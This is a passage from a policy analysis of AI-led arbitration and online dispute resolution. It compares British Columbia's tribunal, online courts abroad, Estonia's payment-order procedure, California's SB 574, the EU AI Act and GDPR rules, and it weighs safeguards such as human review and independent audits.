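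In August 2026 the province's Court of Appeal ruled that airline passengers can bring claims for standard flight-disruption compensation to the tribunal and can assign those claims to third parties (Singh, 2026, *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines*). The tribunal may therefore receive more claims, since a company that collects them could file thousands.

The tribunal spent 2,109 Canadian dollars (roughly US$1,500) for each dispute it closed in 2024/25. Users' fees covered about $92 of that, and taxpayers paid the rest. The average includes many disputes that never needed a decision, so one that reaches a decision must cost considerably more. The parties to an AI-led arbitration pay the whole US$2,500 themselves. The tribunal is cheap to use because it is subsidised, and it may cost no less to run than the arbitration.

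In the tribunal's survey, 80% of users said it had treated them fairly, but only 51% thought it had handled their dispute in good time, down from 67% two years earlier. These ratings are weak evidence of how people feel after losing. Only about 4% of those invited replied, and 71% of respondents were claimants. Where a dispute was heading for a final decision, the tribunal sent the survey while it was still preparing the case.

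### What court review adds

Losing parties filed 33 applications for court review in 2024/25, compared with 1,598 final decisions. The applications equal about 2% of the decisions, although some may concern older decisions.

One case the courts decided that year was about an inflatable hot tub that the owners of a flat kept on their roof terrace. The building's rules allowed only a few items there, including patio furniture. The tribunal decided that the hot tub was patio furniture, partly because it was easy to move, and a judge upheld the decision. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that judges should read a building's rules according to their ordinary meaning and purpose, and that something designed to hold water was not patio furniture. Any condominium owner in the province can now look up the ruling, which would not have been possible if the dispute had gone to confidential arbitration.

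In a case similar to the electrician's, an owner had altered a property and said that the president of the building's council had approved the work. The tribunal decided from the documents that nobody had authorised it. A judge set the decision aside because the tribunal had not properly considered whether it needed a fuller procedure to settle that question. The judge held that an oral hearing may be necessary when people represent themselves, even if neither side asks for one. The AI Arbitrator's rules allow only documents, so the electrician and the contractor could not have an oral hearing.

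Judges don't always demand more procedure. In a dispute over a ceiling repair, a contractor complained that his expert hadn't been able to inspect the ceiling. The court said that he had never asked the tribunal to order an inspection, and that requiring the tribunal to order one without a request could conflict with its duty to be quick and informal.

### England, China and the United States

England and Wales put their existing courts online instead of creating a new tribunal. Since 2018 people have been able to file money claims on a government website, where the defendant can admit the debt, offer instalments or dispute it. The parties to most disputed small money claims must then attend free telephone mediation before a judge hears the case. Money claims made up 85% of county court claims in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly*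 (2026).

Parliament has also created a committee to write rules for online procedure. Its supporters hope to connect the courts with ombudsmen and private mediation services, so that a claimant who can't settle through one of them doesn't have to start again in court.

An opinion piece, Legal Futures' *Don't be fooled by the civil court statistics* (2026), argues that people still wait more than a year even though claims are moving faster. The median wait is that long for larger claims that reach trial, but not for small ones.

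China has gone further by creating separate courts for online disputes. It opened an internet court in Hangzhou, where Alibaba is based, in 2017, and others in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018. They hear disputes that arise online, such as copyright claims, and can handle a case online from filing to judgment. Human judges decide the cases, and the loser can appeal to a higher court.

In the United States, Utah began piloting online small claims in 2018. The two sides exchange messages with the help of a facilitator, and a judge hears the case if they don't settle. Michigan launched its first statewide platform when Bridget McCormack was chief justice, according to IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver.

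Higher participation in an online court doesn't necessarily mean better results for defendants. Suppose 70 out of 100 people sued for a debt ignore an ordinary court and lose by default, while only 60 ignore an online one. If the ten extra people who respond online agree to pay everything the creditor asked for, the default rate falls but they are no better off. An evaluation therefore needs to compare what defendants end up paying and whether they had a defence, as well as how many responded.

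### The Estonian robot judge

Many people believe that Estonia has already replaced some judges with AI. The story goes back to a March 2019 article in Wired. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* repeated it, reporting that officials had asked the country's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for claims below €7,000.

The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the Wired article misleading and denies that the public sector ever had such a project "or even an ambition". The ministry was using machine learning to transcribe hearings and remove names from published judgments.

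Estonia has a semi-automated procedure for debts of up to €8,000. A creditor applies online, and software prepares a payment order from the information supplied, while court staff check matters such as whether the debtor has received the papers. The order has the force of a judgment (Blavatnik School of Government, *Estonia*, 2026). If the debtor objects, the case can move to ordinary proceedings, so the software doesn't decide contested cases.

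Külli Luha, an analyst at the justice ministry, reports that the courts handled 33,934 debt claims this way in 2025, taking an average of 60 days. They granted 63% and moved 22% to ordinary proceedings. Civil cases that a judge decided on the merits took an average of 385 days.

The procedure is quick because nobody weighs the evidence. Estonian courts have to check whether a consumer lender lent responsibly, but the fast procedure gave them no way to do it. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that the courts agreed to temporarily stop using it for payday loan claims. Kai Härmand, a senior judge, said that otherwise "we're just creating more debtors". The number of consumer credit claims in the fast procedure fell by 58% between 2023 and 2025.

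Estonia may now use AI to restore the missing check on responsible lending. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, a set of slides by Lauri, an adviser on the courts, lists AI checks of this kind before a claim reaches a judge, with first drafts of judgments as a next step. Estonia's plan for its courts up to 2030 leaves final responsibility with judges. The ministry said in 2022 that the payment order procedure could one day run on its own, so the robot judge story exaggerated a real interest in automation.

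### Why the European Commission's platform closed

The European Commission opened an online platform for consumer disputes in 2016, and online traders in the EU had to link to it. The platform passed a shopper's complaint to the trader but didn't decide anything itself. An approved dispute body could take the case only if the trader cooperated.

About 200 cases a year, or 2% of complaints, reached a dispute body through the EU's online dispute resolution platform, according to RPC's *EU Online Dispute Regulation Platform discontinued!* (2025). The National Law Review describes the same 2% as the complaints that traders answered. On either reading, shoppers filed about 10,000 complaints a year and nearly all went no further on the platform, though some traders may have contacted the buyer directly. According to ECC Belgium's *The ODR platform came to an end in 2025*, the platform made people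 more aware of ombudsmen and similar services.

The platform stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed on 20 July. The regulation that closed it (European Union, 2024) also required all case information to be deleted by that date. This protected users' privacy, but researchers can no longer use the cases to find out which traders ignored complaints.

Better software would probably not have saved the Commission's platform, because traders lost nothing by ignoring it, whereas an eBay seller who ignores a complaint can lose the buyer's payment within days.

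### AI in judges' chambers

American courts have started to buy AI tools similar to those used in AI-led arbitration. In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, a tool that can summarise hundreds of pages of filings and draft tentative rulings using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The court gave about six civil judges access, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026).

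Riverside County is also testing the tool, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), and documents CalMatters obtained raise the possibility of using it in criminal cases. According to the legal blog Abusive Discretion, the Los Angeles contract is worth about $314,000 and includes plans to assess the tool for family and probate cases as well. The contract would work out to about $52,000 per judge if the six judges were the tool's only users. At least nine other states have pilots of AI for judges, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026).

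A judge may be as tempted as an arbitrator to accept a finished draft. But California judges often publish a tentative ruling before the hearing, so the lawyers can challenge its reasoning before it becomes final. In the AI Arbitrator's procedure, the parties see no draft of the award. The court's final ruling is also public, and the loser can normally appeal once the case ends. However, the parties may never learn that AI helped write the ruling, because under California's standards, judges should consider telling them but don't have to.

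On 9 September 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced that McCormack, its president since 2023 and the most prominent advocate of AI in arbitration, would leave on 2 October to work on AI for courts and judges. Clio, which sells software to law firms, has hired her as general manager of its judiciary business, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*. In the Association's press release, quoted by LawSites (2026), she said she couldn't turn down the chance to build something specifically for judges. Earlier in the year she said that courts "should always have humans in the loop".

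Her move suggests that companies see public courts as a market for methods that private forums tried first. If Clio sells tools both to the lawyers who write the arguments and to the judge who assesses them, the same weakness could affect the work of both. For example, a model that misses a recent change in the law might leave it out of a lawyer's brief and then fail to flag the omission for the judge.

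### Dependence on suppliers

Courts have long depended on outside companies. HMCTS, the agency that runs the courts in England and Wales, has more than 185 contracts with suppliers (HMCTS, 2026). But a company that drafts rulings could have far more influence over who wins than one that maintains a building or a filing system.

The Los Angeles court depends on Learned Hand's developer, which depends on three AI companies. If one of them updates its model, drafts could change for every judge who uses the tool, as some outcomes did in the experiment with two versions of Claude. Once judges have organised their work around the tool, the court may also find it hard to refuse a price rise.

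A court could reduce its dependence on an AI supplier by keeping its own test cases, running them after each update, and insisting on a contract that lets it change supplier. A court can build these tests more easily than a private forum because it already holds thousands of past cases with the parties' full arguments and the judges' reasons. But past rulings are an imperfect standard, and a small court may not have anyone who can run the tests.

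### Which advantages courts can match

Public courts can match the convenience of private forums. British Columbia's tribunal offers guided forms, filing at any hour and decisions without travel, and more than 99% of its users use it online. The tribunal publishes most of its final decisions free of charge, and judges can correct them. It doesn't publish defaults and settlements, but these rarely involve a ruling on a legal question.

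The speed of private forums is harder for public tribunals to match because their budgets don't necessarily grow with their caseloads, so users wait longer when cases increase. A private forum that receives 13% more cases also collects about 13% more in fees and can hire more people.

This is where AI could help public courts most. Pay accounts for 83% of the tribunal's spending. In 2024/25, people filed 8,806 disputes and the tribunal closed 6,928. If AI had saved staff and members a quarter of the time they spent on each dispute, they could have closed about 9,200.

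However, AI also makes it easier to file. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) takes its title from a warning that Susan Griffin, a judge on British Columbia's Court of Appeal, gave litigants in October 2026. The California committee cites a researcher's count of 1,641 legal decisions involving material that AI had invented, most often fake citations. Someone has to check each of those citations, which uses up some of the time that AI saves. A nearly free public forum also has to deal with the weak claims that a forum charging $2,500 a case discourages.

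Courts can't easily move the money themselves, as a marketplace can. Users of British Columbia's tribunal complain that it doesn't enforce its own orders, so a winner whose opponent won't pay has to take the order to court. Courts also can't routinely offer the confidentiality that some companies want from arbitration without giving up the published rulings that make a public decision useful to other people.

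## Which rules and safeguards govern AI arbiters

California's SB 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, governs what arbitrators may leave to AI. It should apply from 1 January 2027, when most California laws signed in 2026 take effect. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk* calls it the first American legislation to set ethical rules for lawyers and arbitrators who use generative AI.

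### What SB 574 requires

The new section 1282.1 of California's Code of Civil Procedure prohibits arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. It also prohibits them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record (the evidence and arguments in the case) without telling the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, letting them comment.

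If the electrician's arbitrator asked a chatbot what extra wiring usually costs, the arbitrator would have to tell both sides before relying on the answer. But this section wouldn't require an arbitrator to tell the parties about using AI to summarise their own documents.

The bill was stricter when the Senate passed it in January. That version, which Puri (2026) reproduces in *AI in ADR*, also said that AI must not replace the arbitrator's independent analysis. It told arbitrators to avoid giving AI any task that "could influence procedural or substantive decisions", which could include even writing a summary. Puri, a mediator and former judge, thought the bill would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in California. The Assembly later removed both provisions, along with one that made arbitrators responsible for every part of an award.

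The American Arbitration Association was the only registered opponent when two Assembly committees considered the bill in the summer. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it said that its own standards shared several of the bill's aims, but that the safeguards could "inadvertently impede innovation". According to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, the association also wanted clearer wording and protection from liability when an arbitrator uses AI. The final section is shorter and simpler but gives no protection from liability.

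### Whether it bars AI-led arbitration

Under the Association's rules, AI makes a preliminary decision and the human arbitrator finalises it. The new law forbids this if a preliminary decision counts as "any part" of the decision-making process. In ARIHQ, the Quebec case about invented citations, the judge treated writing the reasons as part of deciding, which supports that reading.

The bill's author, Senator Tom Umberg, said it requires a human to "make ultimate decisions with respect to arbitration", according to the Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026). An arbitrator who can reject the AI's draft still makes the ultimate decision. The Assembly also deleted the sentence that most clearly covered drafting, but this may have changed little, because the Privacy Committee had described the bill's various prohibitions as "synonyms for 'delegate'".

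The words "any part" support the stricter reading, and a cautious provider would probably assume that the law bars AI-led awards. The law may have little immediate effect on the AI Arbitrator, because it was already unavailable for binding arbitration in California by July 2026.

The section covers only generative AI, so it probably doesn't apply to a program that predicts the winner from a questionnaire and writes nothing. It is also addressed to arbitrators who delegate, and a fully automated service may have no arbitrator who could break the rule. The section sets no penalty, so a losing party would presumably have to persuade a court that the arbitrator had exceeded their powers.

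SB 574 also requires the State Bar, which regulates California's lawyers, to arrange for someone to investigate complaints about arbitration providers, but only those that have volunteered for certification. The investigations will be confidential, but the State Bar may afterwards name a provider that broke the ethical standards.

### What judges have to disclose

The June 2026 version of the bill would have required judges to disclose whether they or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling had relied on generative AI. The Assembly replaced this with a requirement that the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, review its existing standard every two years. The final law requires the Council to "publicly revisit" the standard but doesn't specify when or how often.

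That standard only asks judges to consider disclosing their use of AI, so a judge in Los Angeles won't have to tell lawyers that AI helped to write a ruling. But lawyers will have to tell the court about AI use in every document they submit, including briefs.

### Whether federal law overrides California's rule

Federal law overrides state rules that interfere with the basic features of arbitration, as the Concepcion case showed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) argues that the bill avoids this problem because it guides arbitrators' use of AI and doesn't affect the arbitration of claims. The argument is convincing when an arbitrator secretly uses a chatbot, since the parties never agreed to that, but less so when two companies have chosen an AI-led procedure, because California would then be denying them the arbitration they agreed to.

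The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government in February 2026 that a categorical ban on AI could conflict with federal law unless the Supreme Court rules that the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't allow automated decisions. Horton himself argues in *Forced Robot Arbitration* (2024) that the Act covers only human arbitrators, partly because section 5 refers to substitute arbitrators as "he or they". In 2022 a federal appeals court relied on similar pronouns in patent law when it held that an AI system can't be an inventor.

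Horton admits that the Act's history offers support both for and against AI arbitrators. Congress wanted quicker decisions, which AI can provide. But the Act's supporters also praised arbitrators who knew the trade and could follow its customs instead of legal technicalities.

By contrast, Szalai (2024) holds in *Stranger Disputes* that the Act makes AI awards binding. The table shows what each view would mean for a state that wanted to ban AI decisions.

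| | If the Act covers only human arbitrators (Horton) | If the Act also covers AI (Szalai) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated award | The state can allow or ban it | Federal law probably overrides a ban |
| AI-led award, with a human making the final decision | Federal law may override a ban | Federal law may override a ban |

If Horton is right, California has more freedom to ban fully automated awards than AI-led ones, because AI-led awards have a human arbitrator and so fall under the Federal Arbitration Act.

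Courts would then have to decide how much human involvement is enough. Horton suggests borrowing from State v. Loomis, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's risk score in sentencing as long as it wasn't "the determinative factor". An arbitrator could likewise use AI's output without treating it as conclusive. This rule is reasonable, but it has the same problem of proof as ARIHQ, because only the arbitrator knows how much weight they gave the draft.

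England, Scotland and France require a human arbitrator. Horton thinks a similar rule across the United States would be a mistake, partly because AI could make mass arbitration affordable. The arbitration provider JAMS once asked Uber for $18 million to handle about 12,500 drivers' claims, or roughly $1,440 each. Software could decide them for much less, but the drivers would lose the bargaining power that the high fees give them.

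### The EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates the AI system as well as the person who uses it. The main duties in its AI Act apply to systems classed as high-risk. These include AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, and AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The Act's preamble limits the alternative dispute resolution category to procedures whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. AI that drafts an arbitration award would therefore count as high-risk, while AI that gives advice neither side has to follow probably wouldn't.

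The Act exempts AI that performs a narrow procedural task, prepares material for a human assessment, improves finished human work, or looks for departures from earlier decisions. The exemption doesn't apply if the AI materially influences the outcome or builds profiles of people. It should therefore cover sorting exhibits by date but not drafting an award. It's less clear whether it covers adding legal authorities to a finished award, as the arbitrator in ARIHQ said he had done. A supplier might call that improving finished work, but it led a court to annul the award.

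The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, document how it works, and design it to log its own operation and allow human oversight. A forum that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell anyone affected by its decisions that AI is involved. Anyone for whom a decision has legal effects can ask the forum to explain the AI's role in it.

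If a court orders the forum to produce the logs, they could help a losing party who suspects that the arbitrator never read the draft. However, the Act doesn't require proof that human overseers catch mistakes. It also lets suppliers of dispute-resolution systems assess their own compliance, so the parties have no guarantee of an independent audit.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment came into force six days before the original date (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

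### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision, and ask for a human to intervene.

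A shopper who explicitly agreed to a fully automated award could therefore still ask for a person to look at it, but a company couldn't, because only individuals have this right.

Having an arbitrator sign an AI's draft award may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the draft award might count as the decision if the arbitrator almost always signs it unchanged.

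### Guidelines from arbitration bodies

Professional bodies have also written guidelines, which generally bind an arbitrator only if the parties or the forum adopt them. The guidelines all say that an arbitrator must not hand the decision over to AI, but they differ on what the arbitrator should tell the parties.

The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines don't generally require disclosure of AI use and leave the decision to the circumstances of each case. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, goes further in its 2025 guideline, which encourages arbitrators to consult the parties before using an AI tool and to do without it if the parties disagree about its use. The American Arbitration Association's guidance requires arbitrators to tell the parties which tools they use, check the output against trusted sources and exercise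 independent judgment, according to Bloomberg Government.

Both of California's rules closely follow the wording of the Silicon Valley guidelines. When the phrase "any part of their decisionmaking process" appeared only in voluntary guidelines, a provider could treat it as a statement of principle, but a court may now have to decide exactly what it means.

The guidelines were written mainly for human arbitrators who use AI as a helper. They fit awkwardly with a service like the AI Arbitrator, where the parties know about the AI from the start and it reaches a view on the case before the human arbitrator does.

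### Nine safeguards compared

The table pairs each safeguard with the failure it should prevent. The cost of human review is illustrative, and the cost of a court day is an official California estimate.

| Safeguard | Failure it should prevent | Main cost | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent after the dispute arises | People give up court before they know what claim they will have | Fewer cases reach the cheap forum | A company can refuse and wait for the claimant to give up |
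| Disclosure of AI use | An arbitrator secretly lets AI decide | Very little, if software keeps the record | A notice doesn't show how much the AI influenced the result |
| Human decision | Nobody catches a mistake in the AI's draft | About $200 for an hour's review | The reviewer may sign without reading, or spoil a correct draft |
| Written reasons | The loser can't see why they lost | Very little, if AI drafts them | AI can write persuasive reasons for a wrong result |
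| Published decisions | Only the repeat player knows the forum's record, and nobody else learns the law | Removing names, and less privacy | Parties who want secrecy will go elsewhere |
| Independent audit | A model favours one side or repeats a mistake in many cases | Building test cases and rerunning them after each update | Experts may disagree about the right answers |
| Full appeal to a court | A legal mistake stands | About $10,500 for a court day | The appeal can cost more than the claim is worth |
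| Excluded case types | Weaker parties end up in a forum they never really chose | They lose a cheap forum | Some of them will get no hearing at all |
| Separation of provider from repeat player | The forum favours the companies that send it cases | Someone neutral has to assign and fund cases | Companies may stop offering arbitration |

Disclosure and written reasons are cheap enough to require in every case, even a $400 claim. American law doesn't currently guarantee written reasons. Horton points out that companies can usually contract out of an arbitration provider's rule requiring them, and that courts don't apply constitutional due process to private arbitration.

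An independent audit costs less per case as a forum grows. Suppose an audit costs $100,000 each time the model changes. That is $10 a case if the forum decides 10,000 cases between updates, and $1,000 a case if it decides 100. Above 500 cases, the audit costs less than having a person review every draft at $200 each. It doesn't replace that review, because an audit can find that the model treats emailed approvals wrongly, but only someone who looks at the electrician's case can notice that the site manager's email is missing.

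A full appeal is much harder to justify for small claims. The California estimate of $10,500 covers staff for an eight-hour day, including some jury costs that an appeal wouldn't involve. Even at half that daily rate, a half-day hearing would cost about $2,600, which is more than six times a $400 claim but only 13% of the electrician's $20,000. A cheaper option would let the loser ask a court for permission to appeal on a point of law, as in England. That would address legal mistakes that could affect many people, but most errors of fact would go uncorrected.

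Keeping the provider independent of repeat players addresses an incentive that the other safeguards do not. A public body could assign cases to approved providers in rotation and pay them from a levy on companies, so that no company could choose its own forum. A provider would also have to stop selling rehearsals to the companies whose cases it decides, as the Association can now do with its Resolution Simulator. Some companies might respond by dropping arbitration, as Amazon did. Their customers could then sue, including in class actions, though a customer with an unusual small claim might be worse off.

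Szalai would keep AI arbitrators out of consumer and workplace disputes, even though he thinks the law allows them. Excluding them outright protects a shopper from a bad forum but also keeps the shopper from choosing a good one. Requiring the shopper's consent after the dispute arises gives much the same protection and leaves that choice open, provided the company has bound itself in advance to accept the shopper's decision.

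### Two tracks

A legislature could combine several of these safeguards in a two-track system. Fully automated awards would be limited to small disputes with clear rules, documentary evidence, and money as the only remedy. A person would decide all other disputes. Posner and Saran similarly suggest that AI decide low-stakes cases, subject to review by human judges.

How small a dispute should be depends partly on what human review achieves. Let *R* be the cost of reviewing a draft, *D* the drop in the share of wrong awards that review brings about, and *V* the value of the claim. If a wrong award costs its victim the whole value of the claim and nothing more, review is worth its cost when

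*D* × *V* > *R*, or *V* > *R* ÷ *D*.

The $200 review in the earlier example lowered the weaker AI's error rate by 2.2 percentage points, so the limit would be about $9,100. If a more careful reviewer lowered it by 5 points for the same price, the limit would be $4,000. For a $400 claim, the reviewer would have to prevent a wrong award in half of all cases to be worth the money. If review makes results worse, as it did with the stronger AI, it is not worth paying for at any claim size under the formula.

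A legislature would probably want a much lower limit than the one calculated with the formula. Someone who loses $4,000 can lose their home as a result, and the formula doesn't include the view that only a person should judge another person. Companies might also split large debts into several small claims to stay below the limit.

The structured disputes that suit AI best also tend to be between a company and an individual. Horton names two kinds that AI could decide soon. One is debt collection, where the rules are simple and the evidence is usually undisputed. The National Arbitration Forum handled 214,000 of these cases in 2006, before Minnesota sued it. The other is whether a company has wrongly treated a worker as an independent contractor. A program called Blue J, built from 600 Canadian tax rulings, predicts the answer correctly about 90% of the time. Both kinds often reach arbitration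 through standard terms, so a law that selected cases for AI only by size and simplicity would automate those in which consent is weakest.

Limits on the value of individual claims can also miss large disputes made up of small claims. The Walmart delivery drivers' claims, at roughly $1,200 each, would fall below most limits, but together they came to about $17.8 million and might have depended largely on the same legal question. A limit on the total value of claims that raise the same question would send such a case to a person, preferably in a court that publishes its decisions.

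In the United States, fully automated awards may need new legislation before courts will enforce them under the federal Act. Evans proposes reforms in *The Silicon Arbiter* that cover informed consent, explanations, bias, accountability and court review. If Horton is right, states could act sooner. For example, they could let customers and workers move their cases to the human track at no extra charge and make the company that wrote the contract pay the difference.
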